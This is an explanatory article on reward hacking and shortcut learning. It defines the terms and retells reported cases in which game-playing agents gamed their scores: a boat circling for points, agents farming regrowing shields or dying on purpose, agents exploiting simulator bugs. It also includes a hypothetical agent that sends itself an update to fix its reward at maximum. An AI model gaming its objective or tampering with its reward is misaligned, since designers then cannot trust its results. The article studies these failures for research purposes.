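# Reward hacking and shortcut learning in game-playing agents and image classifiers: the cases and what they share

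## What the two failures are and how training produces them

Reward hacking and shortcut learning are two ways a machine-learning system can score well without doing what its designers wanted. Reward hacking occurs in agents, programs that learn by trial and error to act in a game, a simulation or the physical world. The agent finds behaviour that earns a high score without completing the task. Shortcut learning is best known in image classifiers, programs that label pictures as, for example, "malignant" or "benign". The classifier gets answers right by relying on a cue that has little to do with the object in the picture, and it makes mistakes when that cue no longer predicts the correct label.

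Both problems have persisted as systems have grown. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of unexpected machine behaviour, 16 of them new and first-hand. They conclude that foundation models, the very large networks behind current chatbots, still fail in these ways, sometimes worse than before. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on training agents, treats reward hacking as a daily practical issue.

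### Learning from labels and learning from reward

An image classifier usually learns by *supervised training*. The designers gather pictures and attach a label to each one, for instance the diagnosis that a doctor confirmed. A neural network, in effect a long formula with a great many adjustable numbers (its parameters), turns each picture into a guess. A further formula, the *loss*, measures how far the guess lies from the label. Training changes the parameters a little at a time so as to lower the average loss

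$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ pictures, $y_i$ is its label, $f_\theta$ is the network with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the loss on one picture. Nothing in this expression refers to the reason why a label is correct.

A network could reduce the loss by memorizing the training pictures, so the designers hold back a random part of the collection, the *test set*, and measure accuracy on it. Because the split is random, the test pictures come from the same cameras and clinics as the training pictures and reflect the same habits of the people who took them. Statisticians call such data *i.i.d.*, short for independent and identically distributed.

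*Reinforcement learning* replaces the labels with a score. At each step the agent is in some *state* (in a racing game, the position and speed of every boat), takes an *action* such as steering left, and receives a new state and a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, often with a discount on rewards that come late:

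$$G = R_1+\gamma R_2+\gamma^2R_3+\dots,\qquad 0<\gamma\le 1.$$

Early in training, the agent acts more or less at random. When a series of actions brings more reward than usual, the training algorithm makes those actions more likely in those states, and when it brings less, the algorithm makes them less likely. The agent's actions also determine which states it visits, and therefore what data it learns from. It can reach situations the game's designers never considered, and if one of them happens to yield unusually high reward, training will make the agent more likely to return to it.

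*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides the designer's work into building an agent that is good at optimising reward and building a process that gives it suitable rewards. Doing the first job well does not fix a mistake in the second.

### The intended task and its proxy

The *intended task* is what the designer wants done, whether or not anyone has written it down. Both kinds of training instead optimise a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the task. For a game-playing agent the proxy is the reward, and for an image classifier it is agreement with the labels of one particular collection of pictures. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that scored more by circling over the same three targets than it could have by finishing the course. *Key challenges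 for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* describes a skin-lesion classifier that was more likely to label a lesion malignant when the photograph included a ruler, because rulers and cancer were correlated in the data.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe reward hacking as finding an easy solution that formally maximises the written objective but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent. Their running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot, which could close its eyes if rewarded for seeing no messes, or make new messes if rewarded for each one it cleans up. They class reward hacking as a problem of having the wrong objective, which leads to bad results even with perfect learning and unlimited data.

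In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The specification includes the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as well as the main reward. Exploiting a bug in a simulator therefore counts as specification gaming, because the designer specified the task on a false assumption about the simulator's physics. For most purposes, "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" are synonyms. Everitt and colleagues treat both as labels for unintended reward that an agent obtains for whatever reason.

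Amodei and colleagues list several causes of reward hacking. An agent often perceives only part of the world, so a reward based on its perceptions may not match what actually happened. Large programs have more bugs than small ones. A reward that refers to an abstract idea may need a trained network to recognise that idea, and the network can make mistakes. They also cite *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In their example, an office normally gets cleaner in proportion to the bleach a robot uses, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain.

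Whether a solution counts as a hack depends on what the designer wanted. Krakovna and colleagues compare gaming with move 37 in the program AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move was pivotal and surprised experts, and although AlphaGo's makers had not foreseen it, it was welcomed with delight. Krakovna and colleagues write that such solutions lie on a spectrum, and that there is no objective test for separating the welcome ones from the unwelcome.

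### Shortcuts and the ladder of decision rules

The definition of a shortcut also depends on intention. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as those of the real world. In a toy experiment, the researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of a star from pictures of a moon. In every training picture, the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same placement. When the researchers put the shapes in other places, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to use the object's position and ignore its shape.

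Geirhos and colleagues use this to sort rules into successively narrower groups. The widest contains all possible rules, most of them useless. Some rules fit the training pictures, some of those also fit new pictures from the same source, and only some of those keep working when conditions change.

| Rule for telling a star from a moon | Training pictures | New pictures, same source | Pictures with shapes in new places |
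|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails |
| Look the picture up in a stored list | works | fails | fails |
| Go by location | works | works | fails |
| Go by shape | works | works | works |

The stored list is an example of *overfitting*, which an ordinary test set is meant to catch. The location rule passes that test, and so does the shortcut of counting white pixels, because the moons in the collection are smaller than the stars. Counting pixels would fail if the sizes varied. I.i.d. testing cannot distinguish these rules from the intended one, and Geirhos and colleagues add that the network could not have inferred the difference from its training data either.

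Training produced a rule based on location, though shape would have worked as well. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that two settings of the parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, can both score well on the training data yet differ on later data. Which one training reaches depends partly on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values, and partly on the system's *inductive bias*, meaning all the assumptions that make some rules easier to learn than others.

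Geirhos and colleagues trace that bias to the architecture, the data, the loss and the procedure for adjusting the parameters. Their toy network was fully connected, so it could give each position in the picture its own weight. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same small filters everywhere in a picture. With the usual classification loss, a network tends to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and the usual procedure for adjusting parameters favours simple functions. Larger datasets alone seldom help, since they tend to repeat the same regularities.

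A shortcut causes errors after a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. The shift may be a new hospital, a new camera, or a cow on a beach when the training pictures showed cows on grass. Geirhos and colleagues call tests on such data *out-of-distribution* (o.o.d.) tests and argue that they should become standard practice.

Psychologists had already seen this pattern in Clever Hans, a horse that tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof in Berlin in the early 1900s. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was watching the questioner, who unknowingly shifted posture slightly when the taps reached the right number. Hans generally failed when the questioner did not know the answer. People still use the term "Clever Hans effect" for a correct answer that rests on the wrong cue.

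### Where hacks and shortcuts differ

Geirhos and colleagues count reward hacking as shortcut learning in agents. The two failures are alike in that training favors the proxy over the intended goal when they differ. But the two failures relate differently to the score.

A reward hack earns more reward than the intended behaviour. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the reward that the designer implemented is $J(\pi)$. For the boat, $J(\text{circling}) > J(\text{finishing the course})$, so a perfect optimiser would circle. Better algorithms can make the problem worse. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss.

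A shortcut needs no such advantage. On the training pictures of stars and moons, the location rule and the shape rule are both right every time. The data leave a tie and the inductive bias breaks it. (A shortcut *can* beat the intended rule on the available data, if a ruler happens to carry information that the visible lesion does not. It just doesn't have to.)

A hack can appear in the same environment where the agent trained, with no distribution shift, and anyone who watches the boat will see it. The reward curve alone will look excellent, which is why *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises logging measures of the real task separately from the training reward. A shortcut may stay hidden until someone tests the classifier on different data. The two failures also need different repairs. Adding training pictures with stars in the moons' corners would make the location rule produce errors during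 training, with no change to the labels. More hours of play under the same scoring would only reinforce the boat's circling.

### Goal misgeneralisation and reward tampering

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal even though its reward was right, a failure called *goal misgeneralisation*. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded an agent only for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the agent be capable of the intended goal in the new conditions, fail to pursue it, and behave consistently with some other goal, so an agent that merely gets stuck against a wall does not qualify.

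Goal misgeneralisation occurs in agents, but if failures are grouped by how they affect the score, it belongs with shortcuts. "Run to the end" and "get the coin" earned the same score in training and differed only after a distribution shift. Langosco and colleagues note the resemblance to classifiers that rely on unreliable features.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the intended task, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. *Reward tampering* occurs when an agent improperly influences the process that connects the two. It might alter the program that computes the reward, the human feedback that trains this program, or the information that the program receives. One of their hypothetical agents gets wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to send itself an update that fixes its reward at the maximum. They do not count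 merely gaming a reward function as tampering, so the boat did not tamper when it collected the points on offer without altering the scoring program.

Researchers differ on whether tampering counts as reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues include it, under its older name, wireheading. Their example of a robot that shuts its eyes seems to fit both descriptions, since the robot games a reward for seeing no messes by cutting off the information the reward depends on.

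### What each kind of evidence can establish

OpenAI's account of the boat is a case report, in which people trained an agent, watched it and wrote down what it did. One reliable report shows that a failure can happen, but not how often, because people mostly write up the strange runs. The 26 accounts that Dharna and colleagues selected have the same limit. Inspecting a trained classifier, for instance with a map of the pixels that most affected its answer, can point to a suspect feature, but someone still has to interpret the map.

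To show a cause, a researcher has to change one thing and keep everything else the same. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* describes a collection of skin images in which about half of the benign lesions, and none of the malignant ones, appeared with a coloured patch. The researchers inserted patches into pictures of malignant lesions, and painted artificial skin over the patches in other pictures, to see whether the classifier's answer changed. They also painted over random areas in pictures without a patch, since the painting itself might have changed the answer.

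Measuring how much harm the shortcut does in a clinic requires an *external test*, on data from another site, device or population, rather than a controlled test of that kind. Geirhos and colleagues cite a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals and surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. The drop in performance measures the harm but does not by itself identify the cause, because a new hospital differs from the old ones in its patients and machines as well as in the markers on its films.

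Joar Skalse and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return. They prove that when all policies are considered, including those that choose their actions partly by chance, a proxy can be unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant, or if the two rank every policy alike. Almost any useful proxy therefore allows some policy change that raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given training run will make such a change.

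## Reported cases: agents that collect points instead of doing the task

Researchers who catch an agent gaming its score usually fix the scoring and return to their planned experiment. Most never write up what happened, so much of the record on reward hacking in games comes from people who later asked researchers for their accounts.

### Where the cases come from

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has kept a public list of specification gaming examples since 2018. She merged several older lists and lets anyone submit a case through a form, but includes only clear hacks, not solutions that are merely poor or surprising. By April 2020 the list held about 60 examples, according to Krakovna and colleagues. Its growth doesn't reliably show how common the problem is, because publicity prompts people to submit cases. A comment under *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the online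 post that announced the list, mentions a batch of new submissions after a period of attention.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from the neighbouring field of digital evolution. In this field, a program copies designs with random changes and usually keeps the ones that score best on a *fitness function*, the counterpart of a reward. The organisers wrote to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and picked 32 as "greatest hits". The experimenters supplied the accounts and became co-authors. Not all 32 are failures. In some, evolution found a better solution than the experimenters had thought possible, and in others it arrived at something that already exists in nature.

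Dharna and colleagues extended the project to the rest of machine learning in August 2026. They put out an open call for stories in which an AI had "surprised its creators", especially in ways that might be unsafe, and approached researchers who had told them good ones before. They gathered 16 new accounts and took 10 more from interviews, blog posts and papers, sometimes writing to the researchers for details. They mostly left out tests designed to see whether a model would misbehave. Four of the 26 accounts concern strong or superhuman play, such as AlphaGo's move 37, rather than faulty scores.

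Krakovna, Lehman and Clune all helped to compile the 2026 collection, and some cases appear in more than one of the three collections, so a case that appears twice does not necessarily have two independent sources.

The collections can't show how often agents hack their rewards, because they leave out the runs in which nothing odd happened. Lehman and colleagues printed 32 of 90 submissions, but nobody knows how many experiments the 90 came from or how many others went as planned. The collections also include only hacks that someone noticed, so they would miss any that looked like good play.

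A single case can still be solid evidence for the narrower claim that the odd behaviour scored higher than the intended one. If the game's rules are public, a reader can check this regardless of the number of runs.

### The boat race, at first hand and retold

Most people understand the goal of CoastRunners as finishing a boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing, assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average about 20 percent more than human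 players. OpenAI's post does not give the number of players or training runs behind that figure.

The post suggests training the agent to copy human players, having people rate its play, or training it on many similar games so that it can infer that the goal is to finish the race. It reports no test of any of these remedies. It warns that the last could backfire, since an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as minor everywhere.

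Later retelling changed some details of the story but not its point. OpenAI's post shows a web game running in Universe, the company's software for training and measuring agents. Dharna and colleagues, who aimed in part to check the accuracy of such stories, call it an Atari game and place it in the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard collection of Atari games for this kind of research. They also misquote the post, writing "agent" where it has "player".

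All the versions agree that the agent went in circles, but Krakovna and colleagues' version differs in a more important way. They write that the agent received a *shaping reward* for hitting green blocks, meaning extra reward that designers add to make a task easier to learn. In the original account, the points came with the game, and the mistake was to assume that those points measured racing. Designers who know only the later version would look for the fault in the rewards they had added, and might never examine a score they had taken from someone else.

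### Rewards that grow back

Agents could keep scoring in the lagoon because the targets there kept returning. Something similar happened in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, where a separate agent controls each unit. The task is to defeat the enemy army, but to guide learning, the designers also rewarded damage to an enemy unit's health or shield. Units of the Protoss, one of the game's races, regrow their shields over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents passed up chances to destroy Protoss units, let their shields recover, and then damaged them again.

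Here the designers really had added the reward themselves, so this case fits the description that Krakovna and colleagues gave of the boat. Dharna and colleagues mention that a patch closed the loophole but do not describe the patch, or how the team first spotted the behaviour. A reward that subtracted regrown shields should remove the gain, and so should one that paid only for destroyed units. (Agents in the same benchmark also learned to leave the part of the map that they controlled, which is an exploit of the simulator and not of the score.)

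In an older case, from 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles near its starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal. If the penalty for moving a metre away had equalled the reward for moving a metre closer, a full circle would have earned zero. *Potential-based* shaping, a form of extra reward that cannot change which policy is best, is based on this idea.

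### The arithmetic of a loop

Suppose, as an invented example, that a boat needs 170 steps to reach the finish line, and that crossing it earns 250 points and ends the episode. Otherwise, the episode ends after 1,000 steps. Each loop in the lagoon takes 20 steps and earns 30 points on completion. A boat that loops throughout completes 50 loops and earns 50 × 30 = 1,500 points, six times as much as one that heads straight for the line. A boat that loops for as long as it can and still finishes completes 41 loops and earns 1,230 + 250 = 1,480 points, 20 fewer than one that never finishes.

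| Rules | Finish at once | Loop to the end | Loop, then finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 250 | 1,500 | 1,480 |
| Targets do not reappear | 250 | 30 | 280 |
| Time limit of 500 steps | 250 | 750 | 730 |
| Time limit of 175 steps | 250 | 240 | no time |
| Finishing earns 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,230 |
| Finishing earns 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 3,230 |

If the targets no longer reappear, the ranking reverses no matter how long the episode lasts. The best plan is then to take a short detour for the single set of targets and then run the race.

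A time limit is much less dependable. After nine loops, at step 180, the boat has earned more than the 250 points for finishing, so looping still scores higher if the episode is halved to 500 steps. The limit has to be below 180 steps but at least 170, the number the boat needs to finish. If the course took 200 steps, no limit would work, because any limit long enough to finish the race would also allow ten loops, worth 300 points.

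If the bonus for finishing exceeds 1,500 points, finishing right away scores more than looping to the end. But with any bonus above 270 points, the boat scores highest by circling until the last possible moment and then crossing the line. A team that checked only whether the boat finished would wrongly think it had solved the problem.

These sums count a late point as equal to an early one. Many training algorithms discount late rewards, and that can change the answer. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ per step, the original rules give

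$$250\,\gamma^{169}\approx 46 \quad\text{for finishing at once,}$$

$$30\,(\gamma^{19}+\gamma^{39}+\gamma^{59}+\dots)\approx 136 \quad\text{for looping.}$$

Looping is still worth more. But if finishing earns 1,000 points, going straight to the line is worth about 183, compared with about 174 for one loop followed by the race and 136 for looping alone. With discounting, a bonus that was previously too small is large enough to favour racing, and looping first no longer increases the total. The same scoring rule can therefore favour racing or looping depending on a setting in the training algorithm, which a designer may have chosen for other reasons.

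### Loops that score badly

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, found loops that, unlike the boat's, earned no more points than playing properly would have. They trained agents on 61 Atari games and compared the scores with human world records, where records existed. On half of those games, the better of their two algorithms got no more than about 3 percent of the way from random play to the record, and they looked for reasons.

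In some games, the agent quickly found a loop that gave a small, steady reward and spent its training repeating it. In *Bank Heist*, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, so the agent collected the same bonus repeatedly until the game timed out and never reached a good score. The researchers saw very similar behaviour in *Elevator Action*, *Kangaroo*, *Krull* and *Tutankham*.

In these games the agents were meant to score well, and they failed. The fault lay mainly in the learning, since an agent that has found a reliable source of points may never try the actions that would score higher. In *Kangaroo*, for instance, the agent learned to collect easy points on the first level and never attempted the next. Krakovna's list is meant for clear hacks and not just poor solutions, so it would presumably exclude such cases. They look the same on screen as the boat does, and telling them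 apart requires knowing the best available score.

The distinction is less clear because the agents were not training on the displayed score. Researchers often *clip* rewards, so that anything above 1 counts as 1 and anything below −1 counts as −1. Toromanoff and colleagues describe how clipping reduces the big reward for a run of strikes in *Bowling* to 1. Their agent learned to avoid strikes and spares, since knocking the pins down one at a time gave it more separate rewards. Changing level in *Kangaroo* may also be worth less in training than on screen. In the invented boat race, clipping would reduce the reward for each loop and the bonus for finishing to 1, whether the designer had set the bonus at 250 points or 2,000. Fifty loops would then earn fifty times as much as one finish, and raising the bonus would not help.

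They recommend methods that rescale rewards while preserving their relative size to address clipping, and point to curiosity rewards to address weak exploration. They did not test either against the loops. Their training procedure ends an episode after five minutes without reward, to deal with games that freeze, but a loop that gives a reward every few seconds never triggers that rule.

The researchers reported loops in five of 61 games, which is about as close as these reported cases come to a rate. The count includes only the games in which they happened to notice a loop. They also trained each algorithm only once on most of the games, and a second run might have avoided a loop or produced a new one.

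### Dying on purpose and camping near the entrance

In the Atari game *Road Runner*, the player steers a cartoon bird that flees from a coyote. The bird starts with three lives. It earns points by eating seeds and steel shot and by destroying the coyote, according to the rules given in *OCAtari* (2023), a set of Atari environments for research. A player who gets further through the game should earn more points. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a trick that earlier researchers had reported. The agent gets itself killed at a precise moment near the end of level 1 so that it has to repeat part of the level. It earns more there than it would on level 2, which takes a long time to master.

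Saunders and colleagues call this a *local optimum* because small changes to the policy lower the score, although a very different policy would score higher. A human player would not stay stuck in it. The trick raises the score only while the agent is bad at level 2, and it uses up lives that a competent player would want to keep.

This is one of the few cases with a documented attempt at a repair. A person watched the agent play for 4.5 hours and blocked any action that was about to cost a life on level 1. A classifier trained on those decisions then took over the blocking. This worked for a long time, but after 16 million frames of play, deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no supervision. Videos showed a new version of the trick, in which the agent moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. That position presumably looked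 unlike anything the classifier had learned to block.

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the classifier's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. The agent's death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 without supervision. They also tried letting the agent die but penalising it by much more than the best score it could reach in an episode. Deaths became rarer, but their rate did not seem to be approaching zero. Penalised actions also persisted in *Pong*, which Saunders and colleagues attributed to forgetting. The agent avoided the penalised action for so long that it lost what it had learned about it and had to try the action again.

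Agents playing *NetHack* also stayed in the easy part of the game. To win this 1987 dungeon game, the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. Winning is so rare that a reward for it alone would teach an agent nothing. Designers therefore commonly use the game's own score as the reward, which rises as the player kills monsters, collects gold and goes deeper. In a 2021 competition, as Dharna and colleagues retell it, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there.

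It is less clear than in the boat's case that camping was the best policy under that score. A strong player might well have scored more by going deeper. For agents that would soon have died further down, staying near the entrance may have been the best they could do, as repeating level 1 was for the *Road Runner* agent. The account doesn't describe a fix. An obvious one would be to give more points for depth, but this would have the same problem as the boat's finishing bonus if the agent could not survive long enough to collect them.

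### Measurements that fit more than one behaviour

An agent can also exploit a score without repeating an action. In 2017, Popov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. Instead of stacking the block, the agent flipped it over, which also raised the bottom face and was much easier than picking the block up and placing it.

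Krakovna and colleagues, who retell the case, say a fuller specification would require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, which rules out flipping, and its bottom face to line up with the top face of the blue block, which rules out raising it somewhere else. Each condition is obvious once someone has seen the failure, but they point out that it is easy to leave one out beforehand.

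Karl Sims encountered a similar problem in 1994, which both the 2018 and 2026 collections include. He was evolving virtual creatures to move quickly and selected them by the horizontal speed of their centre of mass. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Dharna and colleagues add that reinforcement learning later produced closely related body shapes in a two-dimensional simulator, so the exploit is not specific to one kind of algorithm. A creature gains speed from falling only once, so a longer trial would presumably have favoured walking. A longer trial makes the boat's behaviour worse, because the boat can keep collecting reward. Whether to lengthen or shorten the test therefore depends on whether the unwanted behaviour can keep earning reward.

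The agent that Peter Whidden trained to play *Pokémon Red* had a different difficulty. The game's natural rewards, such as beating one of its gym leaders, can lie tens of thousands of actions apart. To encourage exploration he added a reward for novelty. His program kept a store $M$ of shrunken screen images and compared each new screen $x$ with them. The agent earned a reward whenever

$$\min_{m\in M} d(x,m) > \tau,$$

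that is, whenever the distance $d$ from $x$ to even its closest match in the store exceeded a threshold $\tau$. The program then added $x$ to the store.

At first this worked, and the agent soon left the starting room. Once outdoors, it stayed in a part of the first town that had animated water, animated flowers and characters walking about. Their movements kept combining into screens that the program had not stored, so the agent could earn steady reward by standing still, which was much easier than travelling to the next town. Whidden raised $\tau$ until the animations no longer counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

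Researchers call this the *noisy TV* problem, after an agent that sits in front of a screen of endless random pictures. Dharna and colleagues observe that an agent would not have been distracted by these flowers if it had received a description of the scene, such as "flowers present", instead of the pixels. It might then have found another source of novelty in the descriptions. They also think the problem was easy to fix because its cause was easy to see. Even with this fix, a threshold high enough to make the agent ignore every animation may also make it ignore a new place that looks much like an old one.

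## Reported cases: agents that exploit bugs in games and simulators

An agent can also fail under a score that measures the task reasonably well, if the game or simulator allows something its makers did not foresee. These cases are not sharply distinct from those caused by a faulty score. For example, Dharna and colleagues class one StarCraft II case as a weakness in the environment because the designers fixed the environment. They write that it would have counted as a flaw in the reward if the designers had added a penalty instead.

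### Two ways to score in Q\*bert

In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and must change the colour of each one to complete a level. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) used an *evolution strategy*, a method from the 1970s, to train networks to play it. In each round, the program added random noise to a network's 1.7 million parameters to make 798 variants and had each variant play one game. It then moved the parameters towards a weighted average of the 50 highest-scoring variants.

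One of the resulting agents collected some points and then stopped trying to finish the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life but earned enough points for killing the enemy to gain an extra one, so it could keep repeating the trick. This case is similar to the score loops because the game's rules worked as designed.

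The other agent found a real bug. After completing the first level, it hopped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million points within the limit of 25,000 steps, while the game never moved on to the second level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not know why this happens.

The training method uses only the ranking of the scores, so it can favour a bug that nobody understands. The top variant in each round gets about 8 percent of the total weight, whether it wins by ten points or by a million. A variant that set off the blinking would almost certainly come first, and the parameters would shift towards it.

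The researchers do not say how many training runs produced the baiting, but their figures suggest that the bug probably appeared in one run out of three. They ran the training three times with their main settings and tested each final network in 30 games, varying only a short idle period at the start. The network that had found the bug scored low in 22 of its games, so it probably triggered the bug in only eight. Eight scores of nearly a million and 22 low ones would average about 263,000, which matches the best of the three runs. The other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

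### A paused game of Tetris

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a way to automate playing games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a home console. One program analyzes a short recording of a person playing and finds values in the console's memory that rise as the player makes progress. It ranks these values by importance, much as one would compare two players by world first and by level only if the worlds were equal. As Murphy explains in the summary of a talk, a second program then searches for the button presses that "win" the most by this measure. It uses an emulator, software that imitates the console.

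In Tetris, the player fits falling pieces together and loses if the pile reaches the top of the screen. Murphy's program stacked the pieces badly and paused the game when it was about to lose. It never unpaused the game, according to a caption from the paper quoted in a reader's comment under Hackaday's *Teaching a Computer to Play Mario Seemingly Through Voodoo* (2013).

The agent paused Tetris with a button that worked as intended, though the game's makers meant it for players who would come back. Pausing froze the memory, so the values used to score the agent could not get worse. Any other sequence of buttons would soon have ended the game, which presumably would have lowered them. The measure did not require play to continue. Unlike the other scores described here, which designers wrote, it was derived from a recording of a person playing Tetris, which gives little evidence about the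 value of stalling.

### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with walls, boxes and ramps. Agents can move, grab an object in front of them and lock it in place. An episode lasts 240 steps, and during the first 96 the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. At each later step, every hider earns 1 point if the whole team is out of sight and loses 1 if a seeker can see any of them, while the seekers get the opposite. This reward closely follows the ordinary rules of the game.

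In early versions, the arena had no edge. Hiders used their head start to grab a movable wall, then ran from the seekers indefinitely, holding the wall behind them as a screen. According to Dharna and colleagues, this meant the hiders would always win. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reports that hiders learned the trick only "in rare cases". Both accounts could be right if the trick emerged in few training runs but seekers could never counter it when it did.

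The researchers added walls around the arena and a penalty of 10 points for going outside an 18-metre square. If the penalty applies at every step, a hider that stays out of sight beyond the boundary loses a net 9 points per step. If it applied only once, the hider could still finish with a high positive score over the 144 steps that count.

Baker and colleagues also studied how the arena's walls affected learning. With randomly placed walls, agents went through six stages of strategy in all three settings tested. Without walls, teams of up to three reached four stages. In two settings with one hider and no walls, the hider got no further than running away with boxes as movable shields.

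In the full arena, the stages built on one another:

- After about 25 million episodes, hiders began to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them.
- After another 75 million, seekers learned to drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in.
- Ten million episodes later, hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them before they built.

After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box and ride the box to the shelter. The researchers, who had expected the previous stage to be the last, called this *box surfing*.

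A person standing on a box cannot move it across a floor by pushing forward with their feet. The feet push the box backwards as hard as the box pushes the person forwards, and the two forces cancel for the pair as a whole. In the simulator, an agent's "move" action applies a force $F$ directly to the agent's body, whether or not it is touching the ground. There is no equal push in the other direction. Grabbing the box ties the two together, so an agent of mass $m$ on a box of mass $M$ accelerates according to

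$$(m+M)\,a = F - f,$$

where $f$ is the friction between the box and the floor. The box slides whenever $F$ is larger than $f$. The designers had presumably pictured agents that moved about on the floor, where a force with no source looks much like walking.

The hiders responded by locking every box before building their shelter. Their reward still kept falling, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

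Other exploits came from how the simulator handles contact between objects. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the arena at just the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and the seekers could no longer reach it. The published accounts do not identify the exact fault. Physics engines generally advance in small time steps and separate overlapping objects with limited force, so a hard push at an awkward angle can drive one object through another. Packt Hub also reports that seekers ran at a wall with a ramp and launched themselves upwards.

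OpenAI's post about the project, *Emergent tool use*, reports that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine. The researchers fixed the endless running, but box surfing stayed in the published experiment as the fifth of the six stages.

### StarCraft II agents that leave the battle

The battlefield in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, where agents also farmed enemy shields for points, had a gap at its edge. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments that gave no extra reward for intermediate steps. The rewards rose, and the team thought the agents were learning to win small battles.

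When the researchers watched the battles, they saw the agents leaving the area where the benchmark controlled them. StarCraft II's built-in AI, which Foerster calls "pretty competent", then took back control of the units and fought the battle, and the agents received the reward for its success.

To win properly, several agents would have had to learn to control their own units and coordinate with one another. Running out of the area took far less learning. The designers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over.

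### Fireballs in a learned copy of Doom

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a simulator built from neural networks. They recorded play in a version of the shooting game Doom, then trained one network to compress each frame into a short list of numbers and a second to predict what would come next. Together, the two networks could generate an imitation of the game, and a small controller learned to play in that imitation without playing the original.

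In the original game, monsters throw fireballs at the player. In early experiments, the agent found movements that kept the monsters in the imitation of the game from firing at all in some episodes. When a fireball began to form, the agent's movements made it disappear.

The agent could do this because the fireballs existed only as predictions. The second network had learned from recordings what usually follows ordinary play, and its predictions became unreliable when the agent moved in ways that were rare or absent in those recordings. The controller could also read the prediction network's internal state, which made its weaknesses easier to find. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. They warn that such a policy looks good in the learned model but fails in the actual game.

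### Items and monsters that were not there

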